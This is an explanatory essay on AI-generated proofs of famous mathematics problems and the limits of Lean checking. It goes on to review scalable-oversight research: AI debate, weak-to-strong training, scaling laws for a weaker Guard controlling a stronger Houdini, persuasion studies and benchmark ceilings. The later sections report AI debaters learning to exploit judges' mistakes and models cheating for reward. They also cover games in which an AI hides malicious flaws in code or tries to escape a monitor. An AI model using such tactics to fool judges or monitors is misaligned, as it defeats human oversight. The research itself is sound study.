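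Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to predict how air and water move. The equations treat a fluid as continuous rather than as separate molecules, and relate its acceleration at each point to pressure, viscosity (the friction within the fluid) and any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which they call a blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution to each.

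According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, a mathematician can win the prize by proving any one of four statements. Two are that smooth flows stay smooth for ever, and the other two are that they can break down. A proof of breakdown may include an outside force on the fluid, such as stirring.

OpenAI's model proved the statements that allow stirring. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inward, stretches like spaghetti, and speeds up as it shrinks. This takes only finite energy. The energy of a moving region depends on its volume and the square of its speed. If a whirl shrinks to half its size in every direction and its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy to 1/8 × 2² = 1/2 of what it was. OpenAI's vortex also changes shape, which makes the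 calculation harder, but its energy stays finite for a similar reason.

The difficult part was keeping the force smooth, as the rules require. You can make up a motion and use the equations to calculate what force would produce it, but if the speed grows without limit, the force usually does too. OpenAI's model found a motion in which the other terms in the equations become enormous but almost cancel, as in 1,000,001 − 1,000,000 = 1, and the force needed to make up the difference stays smooth. The proof left open whether a fluid's speed could grow without limit if nothing stirred it.

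### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set up groups of agents, copies of a new model that could run code and message each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a blowup. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it. OpenAI published both versions on 8 September and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

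The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, or nearly a million books of 100,000 words each. That is about 20 times what a person could read in a lifetime at 10 bits per second, so much of the achievement may have been labour. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the work cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

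People had also been getting close to a solution. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on it using AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI or its agents knew more about their approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies using their work. If Buckmaster is right, some of the guiding ideas came from people, which would make the proof weaker evidence that the model is a better mathematician than they are.

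Mathematicians found the 166-page paper very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". But he said mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct, because the Lean code had passed its check. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Under its rules, a solution must be in print for at least two years and win general acceptance before the institute will consider awarding the prize.

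### What a Lean check guarantees

In Lean, an author has to derive every step from the axioms or from something she has already derived, even a step she could call obvious when writing for people. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks every step. The command "sorry" lets an author leave a gap for later, but anyone can search the finished code for it and for extra assumptions.

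The kernel itself could contain a mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A proof that passes several of these checks is more reliable than one read by a few tired referees.

But Lean checks only the exact statement it is given, which may not mean what it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give essentially this example. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's command for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers gives 0 when the set is empty. If a translation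 uses this command, Lean can prove statements about *n* even though the number the textbook defines doesn't exist.

People can catch mistakes like this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, but someone has to read them. In the spring of 2026 Meta claimed to have used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had said 56 per cent of that book's target statements were done, but he couldn't find one without a fatal error.

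A written proof can also be wrong even though Lean has accepted a translation of it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 but this product is −1. Astra produced a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation might have believed the faulty proof.

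### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. In one step, the proof finds a function from its rate of change in a certain direction. To control *m* derivatives of the answer (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), the paper assumes control of *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The Lean version assumes control of *m* + 5, so it doesn't cover cases where only *m* + 4 are controlled.

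The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up an infinite sum over the points of a flat grid. At distance *r* from the centre, the terms shrink like 1/r³ in the paper and like 1/r⁴ in the Lean code. There are about 2πr grid points near that distance, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/r² and 1/r³, which are both finite. The paper's stronger claim may well be right, but Lean didn't check it.

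The other mismatch is in a step that helps show that two solutions must have the same velocity everywhere. Here the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

These findings don't threaten the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). That is reasonable, but it confirms that nobody can rely on the Lean check when reading the paper. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative version has to verify it herself. She also can't assume that a step she finds baffling is deep, because it might be a mistake.

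Bastounis and colleagues make the more sweeping claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They prove that no program can tell, for every mathematical text, whether its definitions make sense and so whether a faithful translation is possible. Turing similarly proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Programmers can still show that many particular programs stop, and specialists could compare OpenAI's paper with its code line by line, though it would take a long time.

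### Kakeya, Yang–Mills and the Royal Society meeting

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a proof of the Kakeya conjecture. A flat shape can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have no area. The conjecture implies that such a shape must be two-dimensional in a technical sense, and that the same holds in higher dimensions. Mathematicians had proved this for up to three dimensions, and OpenAI said its model had proved it for any number. The company released the model's work on both problems for specialists to study.

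The third proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces and whose predictions are extremely accurate. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory makes mathematical sense, which is roughly the first half of the problem. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and otherwise kept it secret.

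Three days later, leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London. According to Hindustan Times, many complained that the companies were flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers while withholding details of new results. They thought this made needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a Lean expert, said that the companies were doing only one part of the job. In September, OpenAI had set up a group of mathematicians to advise it on releasing results. The group called for the Yang–Mills proof to be released immediately, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post by the mathematician Peter Woit.

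On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. It had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and it published the code. But its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

People disagree about whether they had verified the right result. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless further arguments establish the theory's properties. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit, without establishing much about it. For example, an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 must crowd around at least one point, but knowing this doesn't tell you which. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this excluded kind.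 Edward Witten, who helped write the description, called the proof a "very important milestone", and his co-author Arthur Jaffe was on the committee. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which result the problem requires.

The committee released the 1,147 pages later in November. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit writes that the assessments published with them mostly just check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and that he sees few new ideas. He is a harsh critic of the whole announcement and gave at least part of the manuscript only a quick look, so other specialists may come to judge it more favourably.

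### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup without stirring, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. They hadn't yet released a file of numbers needed for one key step, so others couldn't fully check the paper.

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, a certain function equals zero only at points on a single line. If he was right, the count of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a standard estimate. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper, though he said his work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages.

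The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks, including one with a second, independently written kernel, and found no errors.

Nobody understands the whole proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments, and that he says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with help from AI models, but it is a draft that shows how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them. Readers can learn from it how the proof ends, but not yet why the main inequality is true. A shortened version of the proof followed on 25 November.

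### Badly written, too long or beyond us

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is badly written. Buckmaster called it "terribly written", and Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing", which suggests he thinks people can understand its ideas. We should also expect bad writing from the way AI systems produce these proofs. If a system tries one version after another until Lean accepts one, nothing in that process favours a clear proof over a confusing one.

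The effect of length is easier to estimate. Suppose a specialist needs an hour for each page and works 40 hours a week, or 2,000 hours a year:

| Written proof | Pages | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with stirring | 166 | 4 weeks |
| Yang–Mills | 1,147 | 29 weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | more than 250,000 | more than 125 years |

An hour a page is only a guess, but even at five hours a page, the Navier–Stokes paper would take only about five months to read, so length can't be the main reason that people find it unhelpful. Length could easily be the main reason in the case of the Riemann proof, which would be too long for one person to read even if every page were as clear as a school textbook.

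An older proof shows that a proof can be too long for people to check by hand even when nothing in it is hard to grasp. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there was one, would contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that any five-colour map containing one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needed five colours. So there can be no smallest map needing five colours, and therefore no such map at all. Anyone can follow this plan, but there were too many cases to check by hand, and some mathematicians were unhappy with a proof they couldn't read through, even though the computer was far less intelligent than they were. Later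 mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a proof that a program had checked completely.

People can also write baffling proofs without a computer. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers where *a* + *b* = *c*. He had invented so much new terminology that few specialists could follow him. Two who tried, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week with him in 2018 and concluded that a crucial step didn't work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists remained unconvinced.

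When experts can't follow a proof, its author may be far cleverer than they are, a poor writer, or wrong. A Lean check would have settled whether Mochizuki had proved the conjecture. One has settled this for Navier–Stokes, so the remaining question is whether the paper contains ideas that people can't grasp.

There isn't much evidence that it does. The general idea of a thin vortex held in balance by a smooth force is easy enough to describe. Bastounis and colleagues could explain both versions of the two steps they studied, and the tools involved were standard. Those steps are a tiny part of the proof and were chosen because they didn't match, so they may not be typical. But the Yang–Mills proof also builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the job by the 1990s, and in his view the main obstacle was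 a shortage of people to do the work.

Specialists have also understood at least one of these proofs quickly. Within weeks of the proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers had derived new results from it and explained its method with a puzzle small enough to solve by hand.

The Riemann proof is the best candidate for ideas beyond human grasp. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's admission that Claude surpassed him also suggests that the ideas may be beyond us, but a research student might say the same of her supervisor and catch up a few years later. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it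 is right, a person can prove the hypothesis unaided, though perhaps by an easier route than Claude's.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the trouble is bad writing, somebody could rewrite the Navier–Stokes paper at about the same length, saying what each part is for, and other specialists would then be able to use its methods on new problems. The rewrite may also need to include the kind of story Deutsch asks for, about why the agents tried this vortex and what they had given up on.

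If the trouble is length, a shorter proof or a larger team would help more than clearer writing. Each member would understand her own part well, but nobody could explain how the parts fit together. A good test would be whether readers understand the Riemann proof better each time someone removes unnecessary material. If they do, length was at least part of the problem.

If the ideas in a proof are beyond human understanding, specialists could check any step but couldn't explain why the proof worked or adapt it to other problems, even if it were short and well written and they had years of good teaching. To conclude that the ideas were beyond them, they would also need evidence that there was something to understand, because some true statements may have no better explanation than a long list of cases.

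Mathematicians could look for that evidence by testing understanding directly. Suppose an AI used Lean to settle twenty variations on the Navier–Stokes theorem, such as whether the blowup survives a particular restriction on the stirring, and the answers were kept secret. Two groups of equally good specialists, one that had studied the proof and one that hadn't, could then try to predict which variations were true. A person guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50. If the first group did much better than the second, it had learned something from the proof. If it did no better, but another AI that had read the same proof got nearly all of them right without working out each variation from scratch, the proof probably contained something useful that the specialists had missed.

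The Navier–Stokes paper had been public for two weeks when Maynard and Gómez-Serrano told NPR how little they had learned from it. One failure to learn from it wouldn't show that they never could.

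## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger AI systems

When specialists say that a proof has taught them nothing, nobody has an answer key to show whether they missed something. Researchers who study weaker judges avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They deliberately create a gap in knowledge or ability between the judge and the expert. Some let the expert read a text that the judge can't see, while others use a small AI model as the judge and a larger one as the expert. In both cases, the researchers mark the judge's answers against the known ones. If a way of judging works in these tests, people have some reason to rely on it for questions whose answers nobody can check.

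### Why lies might be harder to defend

Much of this work tests debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

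For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,000 numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one. The honest debater asks the liar for the totals of the first 500 and the last 500. These have to add up to the liar's total, so at least one is wrong, and the honest debater says which. They split that half in the same way, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. This resembles an interactive proof, except that a rival expert chooses the questions.

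A lie is harder to expose when a dishonest debater gives an argument with so many connected steps that his opponent can't find the mistake, even though he knows there is one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments would undermine the original scheme, which, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), let a judge treat one debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position.

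### Debates about a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes early experiments in which people argued for opposite answers to questions about a text. One or two rounds of argument did not significantly help the judges.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had much more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. The debaters argued for three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges had no help, and others questioned a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, an arrangement called consultancy.

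| Judges | No help | One expert | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5 per cent right, so debate closed about 62 per cent of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the full text.

Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the other debater, but less accurate when they heard from a consultant. A consultant has no opponent to point out what he has left out, so the judge has to notice it herself.

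It is less clear that the arguments caused the judges' improvement. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that in Khan's results, judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments. The judges may have benefited mostly from reading the important parts of the story.

### When the judge can see everything

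Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore tried debate on nine sets of questions, and in most of them the judge had the same material as the debaters. The questions covered subjects including mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

Where the researchers did hide a text, the results were like Khan's. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all of them did better still if they could read the text. On text-only questions with nothing hidden, most of the benefit vanished:

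| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Debate still beat consultancy, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 84 per cent of these questions, and judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would score 84 per cent without catching a mistake. Debate made judges better at noticing when the stronger model was wrong, but also a little more likely to reject it when it was right.

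The researchers then read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the key flaw in its opponent's argument, and the judge still missed it. The judge resembled the students who learned nothing from reading better grammar answers than their own, except that the judge had often been shown the mistake.

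### Newer experiments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges with a debater that knew much more than they did, without hiding any text from the judges. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The 507 participants were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the topic.

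Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent among people who read a debate, and fell from 51 to 49 per cent among people who heard from a single expert. The rise is statistically significant, but 58 per cent is only eight points better than guessing. The two groups also finished only nine points apart, and with about 80 to 90 people in each, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Other groups who read debates improved by between 4 and 11 points. None of those gains was significant by itself, but together they make it more likely that debate helped. Small groups that voted after a debate, with confident votes counting for more, were correct 65 per cent of the time.

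Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. When the judges had no false beliefs to correct, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48. These judges were weaker than Opus 4.5 in general ability, but the facts were probably in their training data, so they started out knowing far more than the human judges. They therefore had little to learn from debate and many opportunities to be misled. Claude Sonnet 4 was still more accurate after debate than the people whom debate had helped.

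In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal propose a more exact account of when debate works. They used programming and logic problems that a computer could mark. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the judge did much less checking of its own after reading the criticism. Further rounds of argument added almost no benefit beyond that of a single independent criticism.

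The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two experts work through their disagreement together. With one pair of experts, the weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better on average with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to check than two opposing arguments. But if both experts settle on the same mistake, neither will point it out to the judge.

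In nearly all these experiments, researchers instructed the models to debate but didn't train them to do it. The original plan was to train them by rewarding each for winning, so that honesty would become the best strategy. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 attempts to do this. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, models trained through debate were less likely to earn rewards by cheating than models trained with a standard method.

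### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker supervisor can also train a stronger model by labelling examples for it to learn from, without judging any arguments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task using correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do the task.

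The pupil may learn to do more than copy its teacher. Suppose the teacher is sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and mislabels the sarcastic ones. A pupil that can already recognise sarcasm may work out the task from the other labels, and then sort the sarcastic reviews correctly. It needs the labels only to identify which of its existing abilities to use.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the pupil recovered:

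(pupil's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the larger model achieves with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the pupil 75 and the model with correct labels 90, the share is

(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

A share of 0 means that the pupil did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the bad labels did no harm.

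When a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, labelled language tasks for GPT-4, the larger model typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then rewarded GPT-4 during training for making confident predictions, which made it easier for the model to keep its own answer when it differed from the teacher's label. It then recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap, which in the example would raise the pupil's score from 75 to 84. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is discouraging because developers rely on such predictions to train chatbots.

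GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which already included examples of people doing tasks like these well. Burns and colleagues warn that a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work in its training data, and its knowledge might be harder to draw out. They also warn that future models may be very good at imitating people. Such a model could learn to give the answers its human teachers would give, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may not have already learned how a small model makes mistakes.

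Even when this training works, the small model acting as teacher doesn't verify GPT-4's answers, and it still can't identify which of GPT-4's disagreements with it are improvements. The researchers could identify them because they had the correct answers, which are also needed to calculate the share recovered.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how wide a gap a weaker supervisor can manage. They treated supervision as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the Elo formula from chess turns the difference into the Guard's chance of winning. In the simplest case, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability and the rules favour neither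 side:

| Houdini's lead in general ability | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Engels and colleagues expected skill at any game to stay flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns to count up by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 is certain to win, since the opponent can only reach 17, 18, 19 or 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also safe. A player who knows this can't get any better, and language models' ratings did level off roughly as expected.

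The researchers then tried four games closer to real supervision. In a debate, the Guard was the judge. Stronger models were better judges but hardly more likely to win as debaters, because their opponents improved too. In another game, the Houdini hid a malicious flaw in a computer program and the Guard looked for it. General ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard here, because stronger models were more likely to write a flawed program that worked. They didn't hide the flaws any better. The other two games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, and a role-play in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping.

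People might get round a large gap by taking it in steps. They could use a trusted model to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. Suppose the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability, but the rules give the Guard an advantage worth 400 points. In a single step the two cancel out, and the Guard has a 50 per cent chance. With two steps of 200, the Guard is effectively 200 points ahead each time and has a 76 per cent chance, but it has to win both:

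0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58.

With four steps, the chance falls back to about 52 per cent, because each added step is another opportunity to fail. Without the Guard's advantage, using two steps instead of one would lower the chance from 9 per cent to about 6.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, with the best number of steps for each game, the chance of success across a gap of 400 points was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for hidden flaws and 9.4 per cent for the role-play. The chances were lower for stronger systems. Even the debate figure isn't reassuring, because a judge choosing between two answers by coin toss would be right half the time.

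These numbers depend heavily on the games. The measure of general ability came from a website where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, so it reflects charm as well as intelligence. A model playing an escaping AI in a story may also behave differently from one that is really trying to escape. The more reliable finding is that the same gap in general ability can matter much more in one task than in another, so there may be no single gap beyond which supervision fails.

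### Moved without being informed

Judges in debate experiments try to find the truth, but an AI can change people's minds without improving their judgement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

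The AI systems also raised more money than the canvassers. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised donations by about 7p a person, and talking to an AI raised them by about 21p, compared with a chat about something else.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made an AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI that beat them. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things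 up". False claims also made people feel they had learned a lot just as often as true ones did.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. But a judge's later change of mind would not undo a decision she had already made, such as approving a dangerous experiment.

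These results are a strong warning against relying on a single AI adviser. They are weaker evidence about debate, because nobody contradicted the AI and because policy questions rarely have a known correct answer. In Khan's experiment, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But Khan's debaters had to share 900 words, and Carro's had 100 words a turn, while Hackenburg's AI lost its advantage when it had to be brief. Strict word limits may therefore help protect the judge. Without such limits, debaters might make far more false claims than she could check, even if an opponent was ready to refute each one.

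### Whether missing information is like missing intelligence

A quotation can supply what a judge needs if she lacks only information. For example, a reader who hasn't seen a story can be shown the line in which the captain confesses, and she then knows as much about the confession as the expert does. But a judge who lacks ability may read the whole page and still not see what follows from it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts differed from their judges only in what they could read. Kenton and colleagues argue that future systems will also be better at reasoning and more creative, so experiments should include gaps in reasoning and creativity.

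Debate helped a great deal when researchers hid a text from the judges, and much less reliably when they didn't. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best by supplying facts the judge doesn't have. That fits the results from their own human judges, who knew little about the topics, and from Khan's. So 88 per cent accuracy on questions about a hidden story is not a good estimate of how well people would judge an AI that could out-reason them.

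But a gap in intelligence can sometimes be turned into a gap in information. The judge who couldn't add up 1,000 numbers could still look up one of them once the debaters had narrowed their disagreement to it. When a stronger mind can break its reasoning down like this, the judge needs only patience and a rival expert to tell her where to look. Even then she can fail. In the logic puzzles, the honest debater often found the right place to look and the judge still got it wrong.

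Using a small model to judge a large one is closer to the problem people would face with a superhuman AI. But the researchers could still mark every answer, so none of the questions was beyond human knowledge. Small models may also fail in ways that people don't.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of gap by giving the same questions to two kinds of judge. One would be as able as the debaters but unable to see the text, while the other would have the full text but be too weak to work out the answer. Without help, both would score about equally badly. If debate helped both equally, the experiments with hidden stories would be a better guide to judging a superior mind than they now seem. If it helped only the first, people would need some other way to supervise an AI whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

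## How far tests written by people can measure AI

Researchers could mark the judges in those experiments because the researchers had chosen questions with known answers. To compare the best AI systems directly, examiners also need questions hard enough that even these systems get some wrong. If two systems both score 100 per cent on a spelling test for ten-year-olds, the scores don't show which one spells better. A test has a ceiling, the level above which it no longer separates better performers from worse ones.

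Psychologists describe ceilings with item-response theory, which puts the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. In its simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)),

where e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or a half. The Elo formula has the same shape, with a question in place of an opponent. Suppose two systems have abilities of 3 and 5:

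| Difficulty of the questions | Ability 3 | Ability 5 | Expected difference on a 40-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% | 1.6 questions |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 18.5 questions |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.2 questions |

The two systems look nearly equal on the easy test and very different on the middle one, and both will probably score zero on the hardest. In 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued that people had learned little from this, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

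### Answers that people already know

Epoch AI tried to raise the ceiling with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Its hardest problems, Tier 4, are at research level. A program checks the answers, which are often whole numbers or formulas. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version in September 2026. That is 40 of the 41 problems Epoch hadn't published, so a far more capable system could solve only one more.

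OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of its problems and solutions, so its models may have learned the answers. An earlier result showed no sign of this. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55 per cent of those it didn't. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved nearly all the ones Epoch withheld from OpenAI.

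The examiners also made many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the marking of one problem. When it re-marked the old answers, five versions of OpenAI's models turned out to have solved it. In May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review that used AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that after people had checked these, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems made up 42 per cent of the whole set and included 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If all 19 errors had made the program reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on Tier 4.

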